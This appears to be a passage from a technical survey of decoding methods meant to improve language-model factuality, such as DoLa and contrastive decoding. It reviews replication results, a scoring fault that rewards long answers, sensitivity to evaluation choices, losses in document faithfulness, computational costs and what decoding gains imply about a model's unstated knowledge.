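The ten models had about 7 to 72 billion parameters and appear to be base models. Da Silva and colleagues tested each one on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. They left out written answers because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models needed to judge them. DoLa's best-known result, its gain on written answers, therefore has no exact replication.

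For each model, they tried four ranges of layers for the contrast and then six values of α, which sets the plausibility constraint. They report the combination with the highest MC1 and seem to have picked it on the same questions used for the reported scores, which favours DoLa. Even so, MC1 rose by more than a point on only two models, from 25.7% to 31.8% on LLaMA-7B and from 22.5% to 26.1% on Pythia 6.9B. It changed by less than half a point on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, and fell from 44.2% to 39.2% on Qwen 2 72B.

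On FACTOR, LLaMA-7B gained four points (58.5% to 62.5%) and Pythia lost about three (51.3% to 48.0%). The other eight models' scores changed by −1.1 to +1.0 points, which could be chance.

The two models that gained on TruthfulQA did so only when α was 0, which turns the constraint off. The answers in a multiple-choice test are already written, so if the constraint excludes any token in an answer, the whole answer gets a probability of practically zero. With α at 0.1, LLaMA-7B's MC1 was 25.5%, no better than with ordinary scoring. But turning the constraint off lowered Pythia's accuracy on FACTOR to 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so no single setting worked well on both tests.

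A poor choice of layers can also lower accuracy far more than a good choice raises it. Contrasting with the top quarter of Qwen 2 72B's layers cut its FACTOR accuracy from 82.2% to 61.9%, while using the best range of layers left it almost unchanged.

### A bonus for long answers

Da Silva and colleagues also found a fault in the original multiple-choice scores. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never above zero. Chuang and colleagues instead summed DoLa's log ratios without applying the final softmax. These ratios can be positive, so extra tokens could raise an answer's score.

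If the final layer gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.9 and the earlier layer gives it 0.3, each token adds ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, to the answer's score. A four-token answer then scores 4.4 and a twelve-token answer scores 13.2, although the final layer gave every token the same probability. Ordinary scoring would rank the short answer higher, at −0.4 against −1.3. Some true answers in TruthfulQA are the longest listed for their question, so a bonus for length can look like a gain in truthfulness. Applying the softmax turns the ratios back into probabilities and removes the bonus.

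To show how much the bonus alone could raise scores, Da Silva's team removed the contrast. They shifted the ordinary model's logits so that the lowest was zero, added 20 to every logit, and summed these raw numbers over each answer. They chose 20 because it raised the scores most. The table gives MC2 in percent for the seven models whose baselines agree across the paper's tables.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa, with softmax | DoLa, without softmax | No contrast, length bonus |
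|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

Without the softmax, DoLa seems to improve six of the seven models by 14 to 23 points. With the softmax, only LLaMA-7B and Pythia improve, and Qwen 2 72B loses nearly 17 points. The published rise on LLaMA-7B was from 41% to 64%, so the scoring accounts for about half of it. This agrees with Chuang and colleagues' ablation.

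MC1 has the same weakness, because adding a constant for each token can change which answer ranks first when the answers differ in length. This length bonus alone raised OLMo-7B's MC1 from 25.1% to 34.4%. It may also explain why LLaMA-7B gained nearly as much on MC1 from a contrast with layer 0 as from full DoLa.

### Right and wrong answers at the same layer

DoLa relies on true answers gaining probability in the later layers, while false answers already have it in earlier layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested this by using the logit lens to measure the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers at each layer. Both probabilities stayed low through most of the model and then rose sharply at the same layer.

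An earlier layer then holds no information about which answer is right. If Seattle and Olympia have final probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and an early layer gives each of them 0.00001, the ratios of final to early probability are 50,000 and 40,000, so Seattle still ranks first.

The plots show averages over many questions, so they could hide individual questions where the two answers rise at different layers. The logit lens is also inaccurate on the early layers of some models, but this is a weaker objection here because DoLa decodes the early layers in the same way.

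Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured how informative early-layer predictions are in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the early predictions that DoLa used for its contrast had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. A perfectly even distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.76. The early and final layers' top 25 tokens had an average of 0.43 tokens in common.

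When the early layer spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, DoLa's score for token i becomes

log q_N(i) − log(1/V) = log q_N(i) + log V

The second term is the same for every token, so a softmax removes it and DoLa becomes ordinary decoding. If a test adds up the scores without a softmax, the term adds about 11.8 to an answer's score for each token. This probably explains Llama 3 8B's results in the table, where DoLa changes nothing with the softmax and adds over 14 points without it.

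DoLa's choice of layer also varied very little. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it settled on the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the model's layers and layer 0 when they were the lower half.

Da Silva and colleagues did not find the cause of the late rise. They suspected the second stage of training that many recent models go through, on a smaller amount of better text. However, OLMo already showed the pattern after 100 billion tokens, long before that stage. The number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and other design features did not explain it either. Gemma 2 9B, which learned by imitating another model's predictions, showed yet another pattern, with its top token at a probability of nearly 1 even in the early layers.

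### Two sets of more favourable results

Yu and colleagues tested DoLa as a baseline for their own method, using Hugging Face's code on four instruction-tuned models. They picked DoLa's range of layers separately for each benchmark. Their results are below in percent, with greedy decoding first and DoLa second. The last two columns are for written answers to TruthfulQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Truthful | Informative |
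|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 → 67.3 | 37.0 → 37.3 | 75.4 → 73.4 | 77.2 → 78.2 | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.3 → 52.3 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 67.0 → 68.5 | 66.0 → 66.4 | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 → 33.4 | 18.8 → 18.8 | 59.2 → 60.4 | 35.9 → 36.4 | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 65.6 → 65.5 | 34.8 → 35.0 | 73.7 → 71.0 | 51.6 → 50.5 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 76.5 → 91.1 |

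Recall on TriviaQA and Natural Questions barely changed on any model. The combined score on written TruthfulQA answers rose by 11 to 16 points, which appears to replicate the original result, but the three Llama models' scores rose because they answered more questions, and they also got more of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's share of false answers rose from 11% to 21%. Only Mistral became more informative without becoming less truthful.

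The contrast may not have caused this change. If the early layer's predictions are nearly even, DoLa should leave greedy answers almost unchanged, as it did on TriviaQA. But the DoLa runs also used a repetition penalty of 1.2, and the TruthfulQA prompt contains the words "I have no comment". A penalty that counts the words of the prompt, as Hugging Face's normally does, would discourage that reply even without the contrast. The paper doesn't make clear whether greedy decoding had the same penalty. Running greedy decoding with and without it would show whether the penalty caused the change.

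Yu and colleagues' method builds its amateur by skipping a few of the model's middle layers. This amateur's predictions are much more like the full model's, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 of the top 25 tokens in common. The contrast is more informative, but it also did little for recall, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions.

Sakai and colleagues give the best evidence that DoLa can help newer models. On the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test, DoLa raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 60.6% to 64.6%, LLaMA-3.1-8B from 63.9% to 67.4% and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 56.5% to 61.6%. Gemma-7B and Phi-2 also gained about three to four points. This part has 2,994 items, so five gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. On the news part, four of the five models gained less than a point, which is consistent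 with Da Silva and colleagues' results.

The TruthfulQA gains that Sakai and colleagues report are harder to accept. In their tests, DoLa raised MC2 by about eight points on both Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Da Silva and colleagues found no gain on Mistral-7B or the closely related Llama 3 8B after correcting the scoring. Sakai and colleagues include the softmax in their formula, but they follow DoLa's original test procedure and do not mention the correction, so their scores may contain the length bonus. The bonus should affect FACTOR less, because its true and false sentences usually have about the same length. Rescoring FACTOR's Wikipedia items with the softmax applied would show whether the gains there are real.

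### Instruction-tuned models under stricter controls

Sun's study has the model write answers to TruthfulQA and another language model judge them. Methods that need training data got it from HaluEval, with no TruthfulQA questions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Temperature 0.3 | not given | not given | 61% |
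| Top-p, p = 0.5 | not given | not given | 61% |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| Inference-time intervention, best setting | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Trained adapter (TRACE-LD) | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Self-critique | 75% | 83% | 71% |

The adapter is a small network trained to adjust the model's logits. In self-critique, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it.

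Neither DoLa nor contrastive decoding beat a small change in temperature. But a score near 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, and most of these methods differ from greedy decoding by one to three answers. According to the paper's text, DoLa's seven settings scored between 58% and 60%, so the best may have been slightly ahead. The table is only weak evidence against a gain as large as the 12 to 17 points reported for LLaMA, and it provides almost no evidence about gains of a few points.

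Sun also had to rewrite the DoLa code because the official version does not support Llama 3. An error in the rewrite could have lowered DoLa's scores, but Yu and colleagues used different code on a similar model and found equally little improvement on trivia questions.

According to the abstract, no token-level method improved significantly on the full set of 817 questions. But the only such methods in the full-scale table are a lower temperature and the adapter. The adapter scored 59.1%, compared with 61.1% for greedy decoding, and the difference could be due to chance. The study reports results for DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention only on the 100-question test, so it does not establish the abstract's claim for them.

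Varying the strength of contrastive decoding gave a clearer result. As the strength, α, rose from 0.1 to 2.0, truthfulness rose from 84% to 93%, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Among the informative answers, the share that were true rose from 87% to 95%. A stronger contrast thus gave fewer informative answers, but those were somewhat more reliable. Sun interprets this as caution rather than better knowledge. Refusals had similarly raised truthfulness in the 2023 tests on LLaMA.

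The weakest contrast, α = 0.1, scored 66%, compared with 59% for greedy decoding and 57% for the contrastive decoding result in the main table. This is puzzling because the method should approach greedy decoding as α approaches zero, yet truthfulness at 0.1 was already 18 points higher. Those runs may have differed from the baseline in something besides the contrast. Until someone explains the jump, the study is poor evidence that a mild contrast does not help.

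### Judges, training data and sample size

Sun identifies five features of an evaluation that can change its conclusion, and demonstrates most of them on the adapter.

The choice of judge had the largest effect. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, greedy decoding scored 59% and the adapter 60%. When the same judge's prompt included a grading rubric, the scores were 83% and 80%. With Qwen-235B as the judge, greedy decoding scored 70% and the adapter 49%, a loss of 21 points. The study has no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate.

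Judges can also give unhelpful replies high scores. Yu and colleagues report that their layer-skipping method often made Llama-3.1-8B write "I have no comment" and then give a reason for its uncertainty. Their judges counted such replies as both truthful and informative, which helped the method get the highest combined score in the paper.

Another problem is contamination, where a method's training data overlaps with the test. The adapter gained 7.5 points when 27% of the test questions had been in its training data and only 1.0 when none had, which Sun describes as a sixfold inflation. But in a second experiment in the same paper, a 27% overlap lowered the score by 1.5 points. Testing on training questions is bad practice regardless, but these figures do not establish how large the effect is.

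Missing baselines make a method look better than it is. The adapter's gain of one point on 100 questions seems less interesting given that setting the temperature to 0.3 gained two points. Changes in answer length or refusals can also mislead. The adapter's gain shrank to half a point on answers of matching length and became a loss of 2.2 points when Sun left out refusals.

The last of the five is statistical noise. Changing only the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points. Sun estimates that even the full set of 817 questions cannot reliably reveal an effect below 4.8 points, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 14 points for 100 questions. The paired comparisons look somewhat more sensitive than this estimate suggests, since self-critique's gain of 3.1 points was statistically significant.

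Self-critique gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817, so testing only the 100 would have overstated the effect nearly fourfold.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A user can also ask the model to reason before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), which doesn't change the decoding rule or require access to the model's probabilities. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's combined score from 61% to 73%, a much larger gain than DoLa or contrastive decoding achieved.

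The size of that gain is uncertain. Self-critique scored 73.5% in the same 200-question test but only 64.1% on the full set. Sun gives no full-set result for chain-of-thought prompting, and its gain could shrink in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 76.1% on TruthfulQA without the prompt and scored about the same with it (75.5%).

The evidence is stronger on other benchmarks. On TriviaQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.2% for the Llama model and from 62.8% to 78.8% for the Qwen model. On questions from HaluEval, it raised accuracy by 19 points for Llama and 30 points for Qwen. The adapter lowered all four scores.

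Longer answers do not explain the improvement. When Sun told the model to think briefly and reply in one or two sentences, it scored 75% on TruthfulQA with replies averaging 245 characters, less than half the length of those from greedy decoding. The order of the steps mattered more than length. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly worse than greedy decoding. Rewriting an answer without criticising it worked as well as full self-critique, so the criticism seems to add little.

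The adapter's behaviour may explain why small changes to the logits achieve less. It changed 15.3% of the tokens in an answer, and over half of those were function words such as "the" and "of". The combined score varied by no more than four points across 43 training configurations. These results come from only one adapter, but DoLa and contrastive decoding also act on every token, whether or not a fact depends on it.

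### Why the gains shrink

Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already achieved most of what changing the output probabilities can gain, but this cannot be the main reason for DoLa's failures. Newer models do start much higher on TruthfulQA, and many of them give their chosen answers a very high probability. But OLMo-7B, apparently a base model, starts at an MC1 of 25%, about the same as LLaMA-7B, and gains nothing. Llama 3 8B gained nothing as a base model in one study and nothing as an instruction-tuned model in the other. Instruction tuning also leaves many errors to correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still got a third of the TriviaQA questions wrong with greedy decoding.

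The scoring fault accounts for nearly all of the apparent MC2 gains on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, but some of the gains on LLaMA-7B and Pythia are real. The fault doesn't affect results on written answers, because grading them doesn't involve adding up scores over a fixed text.

The remaining gains seem to depend on the model family. DoLa raises LLaMA-7B's MC1 score by six points but Llama 2 7B's by less than half a point. The two models have almost the same design, so training is a more likely cause of the difference than architecture. Da Silva and colleagues speculate that recent models differ because they are trained on far more text, but they could not test this because they had only a few models and no control over their training. In the corrected tests, the models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better with DoLa than the small ones, and Qwen 2 72B did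 much worse.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failures, because Da Silva's team searched for the best settings, apparently using the test questions. The need for tuning does limit the value of the gains that exist. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DoLa raised Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K score by 0.4 points when the layers were chosen for each benchmark, but lowered it by 1.4 points with the layers that had worked best on TruthfulQA. A user who doesn't know what kind of question comes next would have to use layers that weren't chosen for it.

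Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that describe images. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, they found that contrastive shifts were not specific to hallucinations at any layer, and that the gains in captioning came mostly from the plausibility constraint, which made sampling more like greedy decoding.

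### Models trained to reason

Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. A chain-of-thought prompt may help these models less because they already do much of what it is meant to elicit, but they still make many factual errors. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts on all six benchmarks of long answers. QwQ-32B's average precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ-32B gave more detail, which may explain some of the difference, but DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than DeepSeek-V3 and still had a higher error rate.

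These models therefore leave a lot of room for a better decoding method, but a search found no factuality tests of DoLa or contrastive decoding on them. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies a contrast during reasoning, only at tokens where the model is uncertain, but it aims to improve reasoning rather than factuality. Contrastive decoding improved LLaMA-65B's reasoning but slightly worsened its recall, and the same could happen with a newer model.

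## Costs in text quality, use of documents, computing and access

Some decoding methods make text more repetitive, some weaken a model's use of supplied documents, and many are slow or need access that users of commercial models may not have. Without these drawbacks, even a gain of one or two points in factuality would be worth having.

### Fourteen methods on the same models

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of text quality, covering 14 decoding methods run on Llama 2 models. (This is not the group that developed context-aware decoding.) The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Win rate is how often the model's answer beat that of an older OpenAI model, and diversity measures how little the model repeats itself when continuing news articles. The last two columns average each method's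 scores on 12 datasets, scaled so that the best result of any method on each dataset is 100. One column uses the best settings for each dataset, and the other uses a single setting for all of them.

| Method | FActScore | Win rate | Diversity | Tuned per dataset | One setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.7% | 76.4% | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Beam search | 47.8% | 77.9% | 87.2 | 96.4 | 95.0 |
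| Temperature | 45.1% | 77.8% | 87.2 | 95.0 | 91.1 |
| Top-p | 44.8% | 78.0% | 89.1 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 46.1% | 81.2% | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| DoLa | 36.4% | 55.4% | 47.2 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

Contrastive decoding with a 1.1-billion-parameter amateur model had the highest win rate and diversity of the 14 methods. Its FActScore was 1.4 points above that of greedy decoding, while plain beam search scored 3.1 points above greedy. The three methods with the best FActScores use no randomness, but top-p sampling did as well as greedy decoding, and two less common sampling methods scored about two points higher than greedy. These results give little support to the conclusion Shi and colleagues draw from the top three scores, that random sampling causes more hallucination.

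DoLa did worst in every column because it often failed to stop. In one example, the model finished a text about the snooker player Alex Higgins, then kept writing "To Complete the Text". Shi and colleagues apparently ran DoLa without the usual repetition penalty, since they say they did not test such combinations. Their result therefore shows the risk of omitting the penalty more than it shows how well DoLa can perform.

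On the base model, both contrastive methods produced more diverse text than greedy decoding, which scored 1.8 for diversity because its output was almost entirely repeated loops of text. Contrastive decoding scored 43.7, DoLa 51.7 and top-p 83.2. Instruction tuning removed most of the repetition without any special decoding. It also made the model more confident, lowering average entropy on news text from 2.37 to 0.52, which leaves decoding methods less room to change its output. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 14 methods was 23% of the mean for the 7-billion-parameter base model, 6% for its chat version and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

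*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (2025) compared 11 decoding methods on five medical tasks. Beam search did best, and slower methods tended to produce better text. Larger models were just as sensitive to the choice of method as smaller ones. The study scored text by its resemblance to reference texts, which is not the same as medical accuracy.

### Sensitivity to settings

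The last two columns of the table show the effect of not knowing the task in advance. With one setting for every task, temperature sampling lost 3.9 points and contrastive decoding lost 3.4, which left contrastive decoding only 1.5 points ahead of greedy decoding. On the base model, they lost 11.6 and 9.4 points, respectively. DoLa lost less, but it offered only two ranges of layers to choose from.

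Sampling methods also have to trade accuracy against variety. In tests on reasoning problems in *Beyond Truncation* (2026), top-p often gave the most diverse answers, but its accuracy dropped substantially at high temperatures. Factual-nucleus sampling instead gains accuracy and loses variety.

*Decoding Uncertainty* repeated part of the comparison in 2025, and DoLa did not collapse. On a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned only on example answers, DoLa raised the TriviaQA score from 53.0 to 55.7 and translation quality from 40.2 to 41.3. The TriviaQA score measures word overlap with the reference answer, so shorter replies could account for some of the gain. DoLa made summaries slightly more repetitive on Llama 2 7B Chat and no more repetitive on Zephyr 7B, another chat model.

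Contrastive decoding did very badly in the same tests, with TriviaQA falling to 33.2 and translation to 7.1. The likely reason is the formula, which the paper prints as

z(i) = (1 − β) · z_E(i) − β · z_A(i)

The translation test used β = 0.5, which gives the expert and the amateur equal weight, as in the original log ratio. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the study used β = 0.7, which gives the amateur more than twice the expert's weight. These results are weak evidence about the milder contrast that O'Brien and Lewis used.

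### Less reliable confidence scores

Many systems use token probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer, and contrastive methods change those probabilities. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, DoLa lowered the average entropy on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.41 for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and from 0.44 to 0.26 for Zephyr, but the answers did not improve correspondingly.

The study also measured how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 100 means that rejecting the least confident answers always removes the worst. DoLa lowered this score from 63.0 to 61.2 for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 71.4 to 65.0 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. SLED scored −12.7 for Llama 2, but the log-likelihoods in the paper would require probabilities above 1, so the code probably used raw scores instead of probabilities. A system that combines DoLa with abstention could avoid the drop in DoLa's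 score by taking its confidence from the ordinary final layer, which DoLa computes anyway.

### Weaker use of documents

A more serious problem appears when the user supplies information that differs from what the model has learned. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions that each require several facts. The prompt changes some of the facts, and the model has to reason from the changed versions. In one example, the prompt states that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The model must then name the official language of the country where the spouse of the programme's creator is a citizen. Lee's wife was a US citizen, so the answer faithful to the prompt is "German".

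The table below compares ordinary Llama 2 Chat models with three contrastive methods and with two methods that shift the model's activations, inference-time intervention and TruthX. The first two columns measure factuality. The last two give accuracy on the changed facts with ten worked examples in the prompt, first without written reasoning and then with it.

| Model and method | MC1 | FActScore | Changed facts | With reasoning |
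|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 37.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| 7B, DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| 7B, induce-then-contrast | 46.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| 7B, inference-time intervention | 37.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| 7B, TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 32.7% | 26.5% |
| 13B, ordinary | 37.7% | 52.5% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 13B, DoLa | 37.3% | 59.8% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| 13B, contrastive decoding | 28.2% | 53.5% | 67.1% | 64.9% |
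| 13B, induce-then-contrast | 45.6% | 59.5% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| 13B, inference-time intervention | 38.9% | 55.3% | 74.2% | 65.7% |

Every method lowered accuracy on the changed facts by at least 11 points, usually far more than it raised either measure of factuality. A second procedure, which splits each question into single steps and checks each step for a changed fact, gave similar results. DoLa lowered accuracy under this procedure from 54.5% to 39.4% on the smaller model and from 63.8% to 35.6% on the larger one.

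Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in the model's memory. On 2,000 other questions, they compared the probability of the new answer in the prompt with that of the answer the model had learned. For the ordinary 7B model, the new answer was 33.6 points more probable on average. With TruthX, the learned answer was 7.6 points more probable. With the other three methods, the new answer was still more probable, but by only 7.7 to 23.9 points.

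DoLa might reject an answer given in the prompt. Chuang and colleagues found that predictions for words copied from the question settle by the middle layers. Suppose "German", the answer in the prompt, has a probability of 0.80 in both the premature layer and the final layer, while "English" rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Both pass the plausibility constraint. The ratio of final to premature probability is 1 for "German" and 3 for "English", so DoLa chooses "English" even though the final layer strongly prefers "German".

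However, there are possible explanations other than overconfidence in memory. DoLa made the 7B model less factual on both measures and still lowered its accuracy on the changed facts by 15 points, so better recall did not cause that drop. The contrast may have damaged the model's reasoning or the format of its replies. Bi and colleagues count bad formatting as unfaithfulness, and one of their example replies gives "German" as the answer and then contradicts it. A smaller gap between the two answers' probabilities is also ambiguous, because a contrast between similar predictions makes all probabilities more even. Asking the same questions with true facts in the prompt would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell as much there, the cause would be general damage and not a conflict with memory.

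DeCoRe and HICD made models follow documents more closely, so the loss is not inevitable. But for a system that retrieves documents to correct outdated knowledge, a loss of 15 points would outweigh most of the gains from DoLa and similar methods. No comparable test has shown whether newer models lose as much.

### Time and memory

Sampling less randomly adds almost no computation, while contrastive methods add anywhere from a few percent to the equivalent of several full runs of the model. Shi and colleagues found that contrastive decoding took about 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding with a 7-billion-parameter expert and the 1.1-billion-parameter amateur. The amateur has only 16% as many parameters as the expert, so the added time was greater than the added calculations would suggest. The overhead is smaller when the expert is larger. In *DoubtLess* (2026), which uses a contrast to shorten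 reasoning, two runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model at each step add about 4% to the calculations of a 32-billion-parameter model.

DoLa's overhead depends on how busy the server is. Its developers measured 1 to 8%, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports 11% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports about 3% with four requests at a time. With 128 requests at a time, on different hardware, DoLa produced 3,362 tokens per second, 27% fewer than the 4,578 from ordinary decoding. This is probably because a large batch loads the model's weights once for many requests, while DoLa's extra work on the vocabulary grows with every request. A provider serving many users would therefore lose much more speed to DoLa than the published single-user figures suggest.

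The table's example is a 500-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model that needs 25 milliseconds per token, about the speed of greedy decoding in *Look Before You Leap*. The table excludes the time to read the prompt and counts separate runs as happening one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. The figures for DoLa, contrastive decoding and integrative decoding use ratios measured on different models, and the others are calculated from the number of runs.

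| Method | Extra work | Extra memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, top-p, factual-nucleus | almost none | none | 12.5 s |
| DoLa | output head on several layers | little | 14 s |
| Contrastive decoding, small amateur | one run of the amateur per token | about 2 GB for 1.1 billion parameters | 18 s |
| Context-aware decoding | a second run per token, without the document | stored state of a second text | 25 s |
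| Induce-then-contrast | one run of a second full-size model per token | about 16 GB | 25 s |
| LayerCake | two more runs per token | stored state of two more runs | 38 s |
| Lookback Lens | eight tokens generated for each one kept | stored state of eight continuations | 100 s |
| Agreement among ten samples | ten answers | depends on how many run at once | 125 s, plus matching and merging |
| Integrative decoding, four samples | four answers, then four parallel inputs | stored state of four inputs | 138 s |
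| KCTS, 50 rounds | 50 runs of the model per token | a detector | 625 s, plus the detector |

The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter. Lookahead is left out because the resources it needs depend on the number of candidates and the length of each draft.

Speculative decoding can avoid some of this overhead. Wang and colleagues describe it as a method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run. They also list a version for contrastive decoding. The two methods combine well because contrastive decoding already needs a small model, which can write the drafts.

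Whether a slow decoding method is worth using depends on what else the same computation could achieve. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat scored 24.8% with greedy decoding, 28.8% with the best single-answer method and 36.9% with a vote among 20 samples at a temperature of 0.9. GSM8K tests mathematics, and voting corrects fewer errors of recall, but a 20-sample vote is still a reasonable baseline for any method that takes 20 times as long as greedy decoding.

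### What an interface must provide

The methods need four levels of access:

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished text only | majority voting, universal and atomic self-consistency, the graph method, chain-of-thought prompting, self-critique |
| A setting for temperature or top-p | less random sampling with a fixed setting |
| Next-token probabilities and control over each token | factual-nucleus and REAL sampling, contrastive and context-aware decoding, FUDGE, integrative decoding |
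| Layers, attention or weights | DoLa, SLED, LayerCake, DeCoRe, HICD, Lookback Lens, CoDec, induce-then-contrast with a model's own fine-tuned copy |

In 2024, Shi and colleagues noted that the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only the temperature and top-p settings. *Decoding Uncertainty* similarly reported in 2025 that users of GPT-4 and Gemini cannot freely change the decoding method. Commercial interfaces change often, so users should check the current documentation to see whether a service returns token probabilities, how many it returns at each position, and whether it can continue an answer that the user has begun.

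With all three, a user could imitate some methods in the third row by requesting one token at a time, but a 500-token answer would take 500 requests, or 1,000 with context-aware decoding. A short list of probabilities also causes errors. If a token is among the top five with the document but not without it, the user knows only that its probability without the document is low, but the contrast depends on the exact value. For contrastive decoding, the amateur must also split text into the same tokens as the expert, and few open models split text the same way as a given commercial model.

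Anyone who runs an open model has all four levels of access, but each new model needs its own choice of layers for DoLa or its own amateur model for contrastive decoding. For this reason, Shi and colleagues left both methods out of their tests on other model families. Published code can also differ from the formula in the paper, so a result is easier to reproduce if the paper names the library version and all settings.

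A user who can see only a model's finished text can still sample and compare answers or ask the model to revise them, but pays for the extra tokens. Universal self-consistency with eight answers of 500 tokens each generates 4,000 tokens, all of which the model then has to process as input to choose one answer.

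## What a gain from decoding shows about unstated knowledge

DoLa and several related methods aim to bring out facts that a model has learned but does not state. When a model gives more correct answers after a change of decoding, this may seem to show that it held those facts all along, because the change adds no facts to the model.

Each step of the argument can fail, even though it looks sound in the Washington State example. The argument is that the information favouring Olympia must have been in the weights already, because the weights stay the same while the answer changes from Seattle to Olympia.

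### Facts from elsewhere

Many of the methods add information from a document, a larger model or labelled answers. In ordinary contrastive decoding, the amateur model's weights also contribute information, so a gain shows at most what information the two models contain between them.

Validation data adds much less information. Choosing one of four layer ranges conveys at most two bits, far too few to encode the answers to hundreds of questions. The choice can still fit a method to the way a benchmark phrases its answers.

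### Higher scores without more knowledge

Refusals, vague claims and a bonus for length can raise a model's score even if it gives no more correct answers. Asking short questions and counting refusals as wrong avoids most of these problems.

Even a real increase in correct answers may not come from knowledge of the facts. In about two thirds of US states, the capital is not the largest city. Suppose a model associates the capital and one other large city with each state, but has not learned which is the capital. A rule that always picks the less famous city would be right about two thirds of the time. TruthfulQA has a similar bias because its questions have tempting wrong answers, so a contrast that merely demotes tempting answers could do well on it.

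One check is to ask about the same fact in another way, such as by asking which state has Olympia as its capital. Another is to count the questions that the model answered correctly before but gets wrong with the new method.

The cleanest test of unstated knowledge uses one model, no documents, no labelled answers and settings fixed in advance. Its questions are short and were not chosen for having tempting wrong answers. Less random sampling, DoLa and agreement among samples can all be tested under these conditions. Yu and colleagues ran tests close to these conditions and found that DoLa barely changed accuracy on trivia questions.

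Despite that result, the missing answers may still be in the weights. DoLa may be a poor way to retrieve them, since Da Silva and colleagues found that true and false answers gain probability at the same layer. Getting more direct evidence requires defining what it means for a model to know something.

### Four meanings of "knows"

Researchers use "the model knows the answer" in at least four senses:

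- Greedy decoding gives the right answer.
- The right answer appears in at least one of many samples.
- The model scores right answers above wrong ones, by the probability of writing them or by its reply when asked whether an answer is true.
- A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, scores right answers above wrong ones.

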